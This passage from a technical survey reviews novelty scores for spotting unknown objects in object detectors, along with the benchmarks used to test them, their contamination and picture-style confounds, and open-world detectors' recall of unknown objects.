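On BDD100K the drop is much smaller, from 0.963 to 0.882 in Faster R-CNN, so the loss depends on the training data as well as the layer's position. Even where the score falls to 0.602, the first layer must contain at least as much information as the class outputs, which reach 0.769, because the detector computes those outputs from the box head's features. The distance does not pick up this information in the form it takes there. Lee and colleagues likewise mention that a trained probe can still recover the information that remains in later layers, whereas a plain distance dilutes evidence that lies in a few directions.

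The known and unknown objects in this comparison come from different collections of photographs, so a score may partly reflect the style of the pictures. Even the first backbone stage, which mostly describes local patterns such as edges, reaches an AUROC of 0.933 on OpenImages with the PASCAL VOC detector. When Lee and colleagues applied PLUM to boxes without any object, it still partly separated OpenImages from PASCAL VOC, but it hardly separated COCO from PASCAL VOC. On COCO alone, the AUROC falls from 0.915 at the end of the backbone to 0.607 in the box head, so picture style is unlikely to explain most of the drop.

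An object's box can also make a detector's features and outputs unusual, even when the object's class is known. Lee and colleagues set a single threshold for each score so that it flagged 5% of known objects overall, then grouped the boxes by size and by whether they touched the edge of the image. On BDD100K, MSP flagged 46% of the known objects in the worst group, and energy flagged 53%. They also shifted the sides of each box at random by up to a quarter of its width or height. Although the objects had not changed, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on the box head's second layer fell by 8 to 16 points, while PLUM's fell by at most 0.6 points.

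### Missing familiar features

The familiarity hypothesis is a possible explanation for why these scores often work without measuring novelty. It holds that a network's outputs reveal an unknown object mainly because familiar features are missing, rather than because the network detects anything new. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) starts from this existing hypothesis.

A logit is a weighted sum of features. A hypothetical detector has three features, and its logit for "pedestrian" gives a weight of 3 to legs, 4 to upright posture and 0 to a long horizontal body. It uses the last feature only to recognise buses.

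| Object | Legs | Upright posture | Long horizontal body | Logit for "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in full view | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Camel | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Pedestrian behind a parked car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The camel has a lower logit than the first pedestrian because its posture is less upright. Its long body does not affect the logit. The pedestrian behind the car has an even lower logit because her legs are hidden, so any threshold that flags the camel also flags her. If someone were riding the camel, the box might contain all the familiar features of a pedestrian, and the logit could be as high as 7.

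Real networks show the same pattern. In a network trained on six of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, images of those six classes activated an average of about ten features above a level of 1, compared with about six for images of the other four classes. In a classifier trained on eight PASCAL VOC classes, nearly all the variation in the largest logit for unknown images came from features that raise the logit when a known object is present.

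Rabinowitz and colleagues' attenuation hypothesis is that networks ignore unexpected features, such as the camel's long body, because of small weights. To classify known objects well, the score for each class must be insensitive to many features that matter only to other classes, and training achieves this by giving those features weights near zero. This is harmless for a known object but discards information that could help detect an unknown one.

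COSTARR, their score for image classifiers, tries to recover this information. It takes the raw feature vector and a second vector in which each feature is multiplied by its weight for the predicted class. It joins the two and computes the cosine *c* between the result and the average for correctly classified training images of that class. The score is

score = (1 + c) ÷ 2 × (largest logit, rescaled to between 0 and 1).

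In the table above, the camel's long body would count against it in the raw features, even though it does not in the logit. The COSTARR paper illustrates this with one ImageNet class and the unknown images that a network most confidently assigned to it. The average logits were close, at 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for unknown ones, but the average COSTARR scores were 0.647 and 0.369.

To test the hypothesis, they removed parts of the score. They measured performance on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both labelling known images correctly and rejecting unknown ones. With an older ResNet-50 network, the weighted features alone scored 0.37 to 0.43 on four sets of unknown images, and adding the raw features raised the range to 0.69 to 0.77. With two newer networks, the same addition gained at most 0.006. The discarded information therefore seems to matter a lot in some networks and hardly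 at all in others.

COSTARR comes closer than MSP to detecting novelty directly, because an unexpected feature can lower the score. But it still depends on the network having a feature that responds to whatever is new. If the detector in the example had never needed to learn a feature for long bodies, COSTARR would detect nothing unusual in the camel. The score also measures similarity to known objects, so an unusual pedestrian could still cause a false alarm.

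Rabinowitz and colleagues describe another case where the result depends on the network. An earlier method, PostMax, divides the largest logit by the length of the feature vector, because its designers found that unknown images produced longer vectors. Other researchers have found that unknown images produce shorter vectors, in which case the division would make the score worse.

### Attempted repairs

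A common suggestion is to combine several weak signals. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis distance to MSP after putting both on the same scale. This helped some networks recognise textures as unknown but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If a network gives a dog the same features as a cat, its logits will also be the same, so neither score can distinguish the dog from the cat.

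Another is to train an ensemble, a group of networks, and treat their disagreement as a sign of novelty. Bayesian methods do something similar with a range of plausible weights for one network. The total uncertainty divides into two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of each network + disagreement between networks.

Disagreement between the networks is called epistemic uncertainty, and in theory it grows with distance from the training data. Li and colleagues object that the networks disagree only about which known label to assign. They add that the disagreement shrinks with more training data on the known classes. With unlimited data the networks would agree completely, but unknown objects would still exist. In a test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made a Bayesian classifier worse at detecting unknown objects.

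That test varied only the last layer of the network, where enough data will determine every weight. Training data constrains whole networks less, so they can agree on every pedestrian in the training images and still disagree about a camel, which no training example covers. But they may also all mistake the camel for a pedestrian, for example if each has learned to recognise pedestrians by their legs.

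Outlier exposure adds training images from outside the known classes and trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known labels for those images. Li and colleagues found that this helped a CIFAR-10 classifier recognise most of their sets of unknown images as unknown, but not handwritten digits, which look different from the photographs it had trained on. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy on known classes by more than 10% under changed conditions such as blur or fog. A detector with the same problem would be worse at finding pedestrians in fog. VOS may not reduce accuracy in this way, because it trains a separate score on its invented outliers, and SAFE cannot, because it leaves the detector's weights unchanged.

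Adding an "unknown" class at least trains the network on the right task. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". It recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unknown, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Ilyas and colleagues had more success with objects painted into street scenes, and found that the choice of objects mattered little. Their painted objects were much more varied than cups and skyscrapers, which might explain the difference, though neither experiment tests this.

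Larger networks trained on more data improve the scores. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of MSP was 77% for a ResNet-50 and 56% for the largest network tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. Even with that network, the linear probe still had an error of more than 5%, and a large gap remained between the probe and the best ordinary score.

Part of the improvement may come from training on the supposedly unknown classes. Li and colleagues found that AUROC rose sharply for networks that had trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD pictures come, even though their accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. The final label list had only 1,000 classes, but the networks had learned features for many more. Such features can be useful in practice, but the higher AUROC is weak evidence of how a network would handle objects that were missing from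 its training.

### Why density is not enough

A density model seems better suited to the task because it learns how common different inputs are, without learning to classify them. Earlier, *VOS* justified its energy score as a rough stand-in for this density. Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect density model would not measure novelty. Bayes' rule shows what is missing. For an input x,

odds that x is unknown = [p(x given unknown) ÷ p(x given known)] × prior odds of an unknown.

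A density model trained on known objects estimates only p(x given known), but novelty also depends on how likely unknown objects are to look like x. An unusual pedestrian may have a low density, but if camels and other unknown objects are even less likely to look that way, she is probably still a pedestrian. Conversely, an object with a high density may still be unknown if unknown objects look that way even more often.

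Li and colleagues give an example with a single measurement. It is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 for known objects and 2 for unknown ones. The true density of known objects is highest at 0, so a density score flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A score that flags only large values reaches about 0.92, because unknown objects tend to have larger values. Moving a density model's mean far to the left produces this second scoring rule, but the model then describes the known objects very poorly.

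The same thing happens with real features. The Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a density model with one Gaussian for each class. Li and colleagues fitted such a model to ImageNet features, then gradually replaced its covariance with one that had equal variance in every direction. The model steadily improved at detecting ImageNet-OOD images even as its fit to known images worsened.

Density also depends on details that may have nothing to do with novelty. Suppose the training images contain equal numbers of dogs and cats, divided into 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. Each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that learns the breeds would typically score a dog as more novel than a cat, though both classes are known. Changing the units, for example by measuring brightness on a logarithmic scale, also changes the density of every image and can change how the images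 rank, but it doesn't change the ratio in Bayes' rule.

Some researchers have proposed testing whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. In 1,000 dimensions, a standard Gaussian has its highest density at the origin, yet nearly every point drawn from it lies about 32 units away. A test based on distance from the origin would therefore find the origin atypical, but a test based on the average of a point's coordinates would not, because that average is close to 0 for most points. The developer has to decide which property to test, and the right choice depends on how the unknown objects will differ from the known ones.

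Modern image generators have not removed the problem. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, using its denoising error as the novelty score. The score did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on textures, which the model could often reconstruct accurately even though it had never trained on them.

### What a heuristic score assumes

Novelty scores often work when unknown objects are very different from the known classes. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) describes a "familiarity trap" in which classifiers confidently mistake new classes for similar known ones. Lang and colleagues say that open-set recognition can be easy or extremely challenging, depending on how similar the classes look, and that most earlier work had tested large differences. A good result on very different unknowns is evidence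 about those unknowns, and a developer who expects only that kind may reasonably rely on it.

However, "far" has to mean far in the features the network learned. Dogs are far from trucks to a person, but they were not far in the features of the network that had learned only cars and trucks. Stripes look nothing like most ImageNet objects, but the output scores failed on them too. A developer therefore can't tell from the label list which unknown objects are far.

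A novelty score is a heuristic because it relies on unknown objects having some property that the score can pick up, such as weak logits or features far from every known class. Usually nobody has stated or tested this assumption for the objects the detector will encounter. Images of known classes can show how often the score causes false alarms, but not how many camels it will miss if camels are an unseen class, because that depends on the features the detector computes for camels.

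Li and colleagues recommend methods that try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, such an estimate also requires an assumption about what unknown objects look like. The advantage of these methods would be that the developer has to state this assumption and can test it against examples.

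## How well do the scores work, and what do the benchmarks measure?

Most published results for novelty scores on detected objects come from one benchmark, which Du and colleagues released with VOS in 2022. In 2025, Montoya and colleagues knew of no other.

### The VOS benchmark

The benchmark has two sets of known classes. One is the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, mostly animals, vehicles and furniture. The other is the 10 classes of BDD100K: pedestrian, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic light and traffic sign. The unknown objects come from selected photographs in COCO and OpenImages. Du and colleagues write that they checked these photographs by hand to make sure none contained a known class.

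The benchmark counts each box the detector outputs as known or unknown according to which dataset the image came from, without using the annotators' boxes. A detector trained on VOC runs on VOC test images, where every box counts as known, and then on the COCO or OpenImages photographs, where every box counts as unknown. If those photographs contain no known objects, any box with a known label must be a mistake, so nobody has to check what the box covers. But this rule can misclassify individual boxes. A box on a patch of wall in a COCO photograph counts as an unknown object even though it contains no object, and a box on a camel in the background of a VOC photograph would count as known even though VOC has no camel class.

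Lee and colleagues reran the benchmark in 2026 to compare PLUM with other scores. They set the detector's confidence threshold to the value that gave the best F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on known classes. On VOC, this left 17,155 known detections, 1,216 unknown ones from COCO and 2,171 unknown ones from OpenImages. On BDD100K, it left 206,339 known detections, 2,382 unknown ones from COCO and 1,312 unknown ones from OpenImages.

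The table shows some of their results for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. Each cell gives the AUROC (higher is better), then the FPR95 (lower is better).

| Score | VOC, unknowns from COCO | VOC, unknowns from OpenImages | BDD100K, unknowns from COCO | BDD100K, unknowns from OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.832 / 72.0% | 0.814 / 74.6% | 0.759 / 80.8% | 0.771 / 79.0% |
| Energy | 0.836 / 57.4% | 0.826 / 59.7% | 0.775 / 60.0% | 0.792 / 56.0% |
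| Mahalanobis | 0.580 / 96.9% | 0.554 / 97.6% | 0.881 / 57.0% | 0.871 / 59.5% |
| SAFE | 0.786 / 51.1% | 0.907 / 24.0% | 0.920 / 23.9% | 0.953 / 14.0% |
| VOS | 0.896 / 46.4% | 0.857 / 54.4% | 0.865 / 45.9% | 0.887 / 37.0% |
| PLUM | 0.915 / 44.2% | 0.945 / 29.3% | 0.951 / 24.4% | 0.975 / 13.9% |

PLUM has the highest AUROC in all four columns, though the comparison is by its designers and omits methods that use a second large model. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known detections, PLUM also accepts 44% of the unknown detections from COCO when the detector's known classes are those of VOC. In that test, it would wrongly flag about 860 known detections and correctly flag about 680 unknown ones. With BDD100K and OpenImages, where PLUM does best, it would wrongly flag about 10,300 and correctly flag about 1,130, because the test has so many more known detections than unknown ones.

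The two metrics can rank scores differently. With VOC and COCO, SAFE has a lower AUROC than MSP (0.786 against 0.832), but it accepts fewer unknown detections at the 95% threshold (51% against 72%). AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no developer would choose.

The ranking also depends on the known classes and the detector. The Mahalanobis distance is close to chance on VOC but clearly better than energy on BDD100K. VOS has an AUROC of 0.896 for VOC and COCO in Faster R-CNN, but Lee and colleagues quote an earlier result of 0.544 for the same pairing in Deformable DETR. PLUM has an AUROC of 0.907 in that setting. SAFE scores higher than PLUM on one pairing, VOC and OpenImages, with 0.975 against 0.951.

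### Reruns and controls

Wilson and colleagues report a better figure for SAFE than the one in the table. Their main result is that SAFE reduced the FPR95 on OpenImages from 48.3% to 17.7%, compared with 24.0% in the rerun. The difference is probably due to the backbone. The rerun used a ResNet-50, while the 17.7% probably comes from a RegNetX-4.0, since the 48.3% starting point matches the published result of VOS with that backbone. Wilson and colleagues also averaged over five training runs of SAFE's small network, while the rerun used a single published copy. The two figures are therefore compatible, but comparing 17.7% with PLUM's 29.3% would exaggerate SAFE's advantage.

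The differences are smaller for VOS. Du and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 47.5% for VOC and COCO and 51.3% for VOC and OpenImages, averaged over three training runs. The rerun, which used one public copy of the detector, gave 46.4% and 54.4%. Both results are within two published standard deviations (2.9 and 1.6 points) of the reported averages. The backbone matters more. Changing it from ResNet-50 to RegNetX-4.0 lowered the published FPR95 of VOS for BDD100K and OpenImages from 35.5% to 27.2%.

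Du and colleagues also ran controls to show how much the virtual outliers contribute. On VOC and COCO, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.837 without extra training, 0.860 after training against plain Gaussian noise, and 0.887 after training against VOS's carefully sampled virtual outliers. Adding noise to the features of known objects gave at most 0.680, and using region proposals that matched no labelled object gave at most 0.773, both worse than no extra training. Real outlier photographs from OpenImages gave 0.902, only slightly more than VOS.

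In another control, the detector had an extra "unknown" class, with the virtual outliers as examples. The FPR95 was 65.3%, compared with 47.5% for VOS. This supports Isaac-Medina and Breckon's decision to avoid an extra class, though painted objects may be better examples than virtual outliers.

### Known objects in the unknown sets

The benchmark's rule only works if the COCO and OpenImages photographs contain no known objects. Montoya and colleagues rechecked them and found that many do, counting 106 images with people or parts of people, 142 with dining tables, and 4 with other known classes. Some of the people had labels, such as "human hand" or "human hair" in OpenImages. Most of the dining tables had no label because the annotators had instead labelled the pizza, forks and wine glasses on them. According to Lee and colleagues, *Mitigating hallucinations in YOLO-based object detection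 models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also counted known objects in these sets.

When a detector correctly finds a person in one of these photographs, the benchmark counts the box as an unknown object. A good novelty score treats the person as known, which the benchmark counts as an error. Suppose a tenth of the detections labelled unknown are actually known objects, and a perfect score ranks them just like the other known ones. Its AUROC would then be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and its FPR95 would be 0.1 × 95% = 9.5%, even though it separates known from unknown objects perfectly. A score that flags the person merely because the photograph looks like one from COCO would get better results, so contamination lowers the results of some scores and raises those of others.

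Montoya and colleagues removed these images to make a cleaner benchmark, FindMeIfYouCan. For BDD100K they changed nothing else, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. On the original COCO set, energy had an AUROC of 0.775 and MSP had 0.759. On the cleaned set, they report 0.724 for energy and 0.800 for MSP, so the order reverses. Part of the change may come from software differences, since the two groups computed the scores separately. Still, details such as image selection and software can change the results by more than the gap between two scores in the original benchmark.

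### Images without detections

In many of the benchmark's photographs the detector finds nothing. Montoya and colleagues give the share of images in which no box passed the confidence threshold:

| Detector | VOC, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36% | 27% | 45% | 59% |
| Faster R-CNN trained with VOS | 33% | 24% | 40% | 54% |

In the worst case, then, the published AUROC and FPR95 describe only about 40% of the photographs, and even those can contain ignored objects.

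The second row of the table also raises a problem for comparisons. VOS changes the detector, so the retrained detector outputs boxes in some photographs where the ordinary one does not. Lee and colleagues evaluated each retrained detector on its own detections, so the AUROCs of VOS and PLUM are computed on partly different sets of objects. In principle, a method could raise its AUROC just by making the detector output no boxes for the unknown objects that are hardest to flag.

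Researchers had already criticised such tests. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) proposed a test that requires the detector to estimate its uncertainty for the entire scene, and also measures how well it performs under changed conditions and whether its confidences are well calibrated. A scene-level estimate can in principle warn about a camel that the detector hasn't drawn a box around, but it doesn't show where the camel is.

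### Near, far and farther unknowns

FindMeIfYouCan divides the unknown objects by their similarity to the known classes. For detectors trained on VOC, Montoya and colleagues put images in the near split if they contained classes similar to a known class in both appearance and meaning, and put the rest in the far split. Examples of near classes are zebras (like horses), bears and foxes (like dogs), leopards (like cats), laptops (like televisions) and beds (like sofas). They assigned images automatically from the labels, checked each one by hand, and added new images from COCO and OpenImages.

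The benchmark has 7,767 images in total. It has only one split for detectors trained on BDD100K, called "farther". The images were compared using CLIP, a network that gives similar feature vectors to images with similar content and style. The BDD100K street scenes were less similar to their unknown sets than the VOC images were to theirs, which supports the name. However, the known classes and training images also differ between the "far" and "farther" splits, so comparing results on the two doesn't isolate the effect of similarity.

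Unlike the VOS benchmark, FindMeIfYouCan compares detections with the annotators' boxes, and a box matches an object if their intersection over union is at least 0.5. It adds these metrics:

- unknown recall = unknown objects boxed and flagged ÷ all labelled unknown objects
- normalised open-set error = unknown objects boxed but given a known label ÷ all labelled unknown objects
- unknown precision = flagged boxes that match a labelled unknown object ÷ all flagged boxes

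A detector either flags a labelled unknown object as unknown, mistakes it for a known class, or ignores it. The share of ignored objects is therefore 100% minus unknown recall and open-set error. The table shows this share for three detectors on the COCO splits, using one score for each. The last column is approximate because the sum of the other two shares varies slightly with the score.

| Detector and score | Split | AUROC | Unknown recall | Open-set error | Ignored |
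|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, energy | near | 0.865 | 24.8% | 16.0% | 59% |
| | far | 0.823 | 9.9% | 9.8% | 80% |
| | farther | 0.724 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 95% |
| YOLOv8, MSP | near | 0.852 | 11.0% | 32.3% | 57% |
| | far | 0.814 | 5.7% | 18.7% | 76% |
| | farther | 0.694 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 94% |
| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis | near | 0.966 | 22.8% | 0.9% | 76% |
| | far | 0.872 | 6.6% | 0.7% | 93% |
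| | farther | 0.991 | 25.0% | 0.2% | 75% |

In every row, the detector ignores more than half of the unknown objects. On average across detectors, the scores flagged about 14% of the near unknowns. On the farther splits, scores that use the class outputs flagged about 3%, and those that use only features flagged about 9%.

Montoya and colleagues conclude that near unknowns are easier to locate but also easier to mistake for known objects. The table supports the first claim, since Faster R-CNN boxes about 41% of the near objects and 20% of the far ones. The second claim needs a qualification, because the results don't show that the novelty score itself has more trouble with near unknowns. Open-set error is a share of all unknown objects, so it rises when the detector boxes more of them, even if the score works equally well. Among the COCO objects that Faster R-CNN boxed, energy flagged 61%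 of the near ones and 50% of the far ones. On OpenImages, it flagged 46% of the near ones and 53% of the far ones.

No score was best everywhere. On Faster R-CNN with the VOC classes, the most consistent was GEN, which sums √(p(1 − p)) over the class probabilities to measure how uncertain the detector is. On the near COCO split, its AUROC was 0.874 and its unknown recall was 26%, but with RT-DETR these fell to 0.749 and zero. Energy also failed on RT-DETR, with an FPR95 of 97.7%. Like Deformable DETR, RT-DETR gives each class its own yes-or-no output, and energy does not suit such outputs. The Mahalanobis distance was the best or nearly the best score on RT-DETR, but on Faster R-CNN with the VOC classes it flagged only 0.2% of the near COCO unknowns.

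RT-DETR's good results may partly reflect its earlier training on COCO. Montoya and colleagues took a version already trained on COCO and fine-tuned it on VOC or BDD100K. COCO's labels include zebras, bears, laptops and beds, so the network had learned to detect many of the "unknown" classes before the test. The COCO splits also include pictures from COCO's training set, and RT-DETR had probably trained on some of them. This exposure may explain why it boxes at least a quarter of the farther COCO objects, while the other two detectors box about 5%. It may also explain why MSP has an AUROC of 0.942 on the near COCO split but only 0.627 on the near OpenImages split, although the classes in the two splits also differ.

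Unknown precision can be misleading when a score flags very few boxes. The Mahalanobis distance on Faster R-CNN had a precision of 86% on the near COCO split, but a recall of only 0.2%. On the farther splits, precision was often around 20%, so most flagged boxes did not match any labelled unknown object. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that some of those boxes may have covered real objects that nobody had labelled, and for this reason they recommend keeping AUROC and FPR95 alongside the new metrics. Unlabelled objects also distort recall. Recall also gives every labelled object the same weight, so missing a spoon in COCO lowers it as much as missing a bear, although a driving detector can safely ignore spoons.

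All these figures depend on the confidence threshold, since a lower one would give the novelty score more unknown objects to flag, along with more boxes on nothing. (The next section covers methods that reduce the number of ignored objects.)

### Boxes without objects

The VOS benchmark takes its known and unknown objects from different photo collections, so a score could do well by responding to a collection's typical scenes, camera or image processing.

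Lee and colleagues tested for this with background boxes. For each detection, they placed a box of the same size at a random position in the same image, where it overlapped no detection. They then measured how well the novelty scores of these boxes separated known images from unknown images. If a score depends only on the object, the AUROC should be 0.5. The table shows how far each score's AUROC was from 0.5, in either direction.

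| Score | VOC, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Energy | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| SAFE | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| VOS | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| PLUM | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

For VOC and OpenImages, PLUM had an AUROC of 0.735 on boxes that were supposed to contain no object, so part of its 0.945 on real detections may come from differences between the two datasets' photographs. In the other three pairings, its AUROC on such boxes was within 0.06 of chance. SAFE's was much further from chance in all four pairings, and furthest in the three where it did best on real detections.

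The boxes in this test avoid everything the detector found, but they can still land on objects it missed, and the COCO and OpenImages photographs contain many of those. A score that reacts to a missed zebra would then fail the test even though it should react. This can hardly explain the whole effect, because scores computed on the same boxes differ so much.

A further test by Lee and colleagues supports that reading. They kept the unknown objects from COCO but took the known objects from COCO photographs too, so both had the same source. SAFE's AUROC fell by 28 points, to near chance, while PLUM's changed by less than one point. SAFE learns from images with added noise, so it seems plausible that it also reacts to differences in image processing between collections.

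According to Lee and colleagues, *Incremental object-based novelty detection with feedback loop* (Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi, 2025) found that the advantage of VOS largely disappears when the known and unknown objects both come from COCO. This does not fit easily with Lee and colleagues' own same-source test, in which the AUROC of VOS changed by only 0.1 points and that of plain energy by 1.2. The two studies may have used different detectors or classes. Either way, the lead of VOS over simpler scores is less certain than the original benchmark suggests.

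Even the position of a box can give away the source. In the BDD100K test with Deformable DETR, 2.7% of known detections touched the edge of the image, compared with 31.7% of the unknown ones from COCO. A "novelty score" that flagged every box at the edge and nothing else would have an AUROC of

0.5 + (0.317 − 0.027) ÷ 2 = 0.645.

PLUM compares boxes at the edge only with other boxes at the edge, so this difference does not raise its AUROC. This restriction and the correction for box size lowered PLUM's average AUROC on BDD100K with that detector from 0.958 to 0.944. The lower number is probably the better estimate of how well it recognises unknown objects.

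### What a high AUROC means for a user

One of the best results in FindMeIfYouCan for a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K comes from LaRD, a score that Montoya and colleagues compute from features inside the region proposal network. On the farther OpenImages split, LaRD has an AUROC of 0.977 and an FPR95 of 8.6%, but its unknown recall is 3.4%. The recall is low because the detector boxed only about 4% of the labelled unknown objects, and no score can flag an object that the detector hasn't boxed.

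The AUROC of 0.977 means that LaRD almost always ranks this detector's boxes in street scenes as more familiar than its boxes in OpenImages photographs. This is good evidence that LaRD would catch most of the detector's mistakes in photographs of that kind. It is very little evidence about whether the detector would draw a box around an unfamiliar object, such as a camel, at all.

When known and unknown objects come from different image collections, a score can separate them partly by picture style. A car's camera removes that difference because it records an unknown object, such as a camel, in the same style as the pedestrians, and often in the same frame. For a driving system, an AUROC measured on known and unknown objects filmed by the same camera would be more informative than a higher AUROC measured across two collections. The developer would also need to report how many of the unknown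 objects the detector drew a box around, and how many false alarms the chosen threshold causes per hour of driving.

Such a test would still cover only the unknown classes that someone had filmed, and a high AUROC on deer and goats would not guarantee a high AUROC on camels.

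## Can a detector find objects it has no class for?

A novelty score needs a box, so even a perfect score cannot flag an object from an unknown class, such as a camel, if the detector draws no box around it. Lowering the confidence threshold produces more boxes to score, but it also causes more mistakes on known classes (Martinez-Seras, Del Ser and colleagues, 2024, *On the Inherent Robustness of One-Stage Object Detection against Out-of-Distribution Data*). The alternative is to change how the detector finds objects, so that it draws a box around a camel even though it has no class for camels.

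Joseph and colleagues named this task open-world object detection in 2021. The detector has to draw boxes around objects outside its known classes, mark them "unknown", and learn their classes later if annotators supply labels.

### Scoring how well a box fits

Ordinary training lowers the objectness score of an unlabelled dog because it treats the dog as background. The Object Localization Network (OLN) avoids this by learning how well a box fits an object instead of whether the box contains an object or background. According to *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2022), OLN's proposal stage measures fit by predicting centredness, and its second stage does so by predicting the intersection over union between the box and a labelled object.

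Centredness describes how close a position is to the middle of an object's box. Writing l, r, t and b for the distances to the left, right, top and bottom edges, *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (2023) defines it as

centredness = √[(smaller of l, r ÷ larger of l, r) × (smaller of t, b ÷ larger of t, b)].

It is 1 at the centre. At a point midway between top and bottom, 20 pixels from the left edge and 80 from the right, it is √(20 ÷ 80) = 0.5.

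The choice of training examples keeps these detectors from learning to give unknown objects low scores. The 2023 detector trains its centredness score only at positions inside labelled boxes. *Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals* (2022) describes OLN as learning localisation from a sample of 256 proposals that each overlap a labelled object by more than 0.3. A proposal around an unlabelled dog overlaps no labelled object, so it is left out of training and its score is not pushed down. The network learns what a tight box looks like from cars and pedestrians, and this may carry over to unknown objects such as camels.

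*Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals* applies the same idea to a one-stage detector and argues that overlap is a better measure than centredness. A position can be perfectly centred while the predicted box is far too large, and only the overlap would show the error. In the paper's experiments, centredness was also harder to learn.

Some bias towards known classes remains, because every example of a good fit comes from a known class. A network that has only learned how boxes fit vehicles and people may give a poor score to a correct box around something shaped very differently, such as a chain across a driveway.

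### Using unlabelled objects as examples

Other methods look for unlabelled objects in the training images and label them "unknown" automatically. These automatic labels are known as pseudo-labels. UNKAD, the method in *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection*, shows the steps clearly. It first trains the proposal network of a Faster R-CNN in the usual way. It then takes the proposals that match labelled objects, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their objectness scores, and sets a threshold:

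threshold = μ + σ.

Any proposal that scores above the threshold and overlaps no labelled object by more than 0.3 becomes an example of "unknown". The threshold is strict, since only about one in six labelled objects would score above it if the scores followed a normal distribution.

The box head then trains with an extra "unknown" class, and the whole procedure runs a second time. At test time, UNKAD labels a box "unknown" if that class scores highest. It also does so if background scores highest but the objectness score is above the threshold, which recovers some objects that the box head would have discarded.

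ORE, Joseph and colleagues' detector, also selects pseudo-labels by proposal score. OW-DETR, a transformer detector from 2022, selects boxes where the backbone's feature activations are strong.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knowing the Unknown* that pseudo-labels can only cover classes that appear in the training images, which are a small fraction of all classes. They add that pseudo-labeling methods often mistake background for objects. If the street images contain dogs and billboards but no camels, the detector can find a camel only to the extent that it resembles the pseudo-labeled objects.

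PROB, from 2023, needs no pseudo-labels. It fits a single Gaussian distribution to the feature vectors from which a transformer detector computes its boxes, and trains the detector so that the features of known objects from every class lie near the centre. It treats a box whose features lie near the centre as likely to contain an object. The Mahalanobis score uses distance in the opposite way, treating a large distance as a sign of novelty. PROB flags a camel as unknown only if its features are close enough to those of known objects in general to count as an object, yet different enough from those of each known class.

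### Unknown recall since 2021

Most open-world detectors are tested on two benchmarks built from COCO's 80 classes, M-OWODB and S-OWODB. In the first task of M-OWODB, the detector has labels for the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, and the other 60 are unknown. Later tasks add labels for more of the 60. S-OWODB keeps related classes in the same task, so fewer of its unknown classes resemble a known one.

The main metric is unknown recall, given here in percent. The table combines figures from Lv and colleagues and from *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

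| Detector | M-OWODB, task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | S-OWODB, task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE (2021) | 4.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| OW-DETR (2022) | 7.5 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| PROB (2023) | 19.4 | 17.4 | 19.6 | 17.6 | 22.3 | 24.8 |
| OrthogonalDet (2024) | 24.6 | 26.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 | 27.9 | 31.9 |
| CROWD (2025) | 42.9 | 31.4 | 34.7 | 30.4 | 25.5 | 38.1 |
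| NEST (2026) | 43.5 | 31.0 | 36.4 | 30.8 | 29.8 | 37.3 |
| IPOW (2026) | 50.1 | 41.9 | 46.3 | 34.7 | 32.6 | 44.3 |

In the first M-OWODB task, unknown recall rose from 4.9% to 50.1% in five years. Known-class mAP also rose, from 56.0 for ORE to 62.4 for both NEST and IPOW. IPOW (Lv and colleagues) has the highest recall in every column. *REAL-OW* (2026) also claims the best results on both benchmarks, but only among methods that use no pseudo-labels from large outside models.

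A detector can raise its recall by labelling more boxes "unknown", so Lv and colleagues reran CROWD with a limit of 100 boxes per image. But 100 boxes is still a lot for an image that may contain five unknown objects, and the table does not show how many of the boxes were wrong.

The benchmarks also provide little evidence about classes that are completely absent from training, because the unknown objects belong to everyday COCO classes, and many of them may appear without labels in the training images. COCO has no camel class, so a camel in a test image would not count towards recall.

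### Attributes shared by several classes

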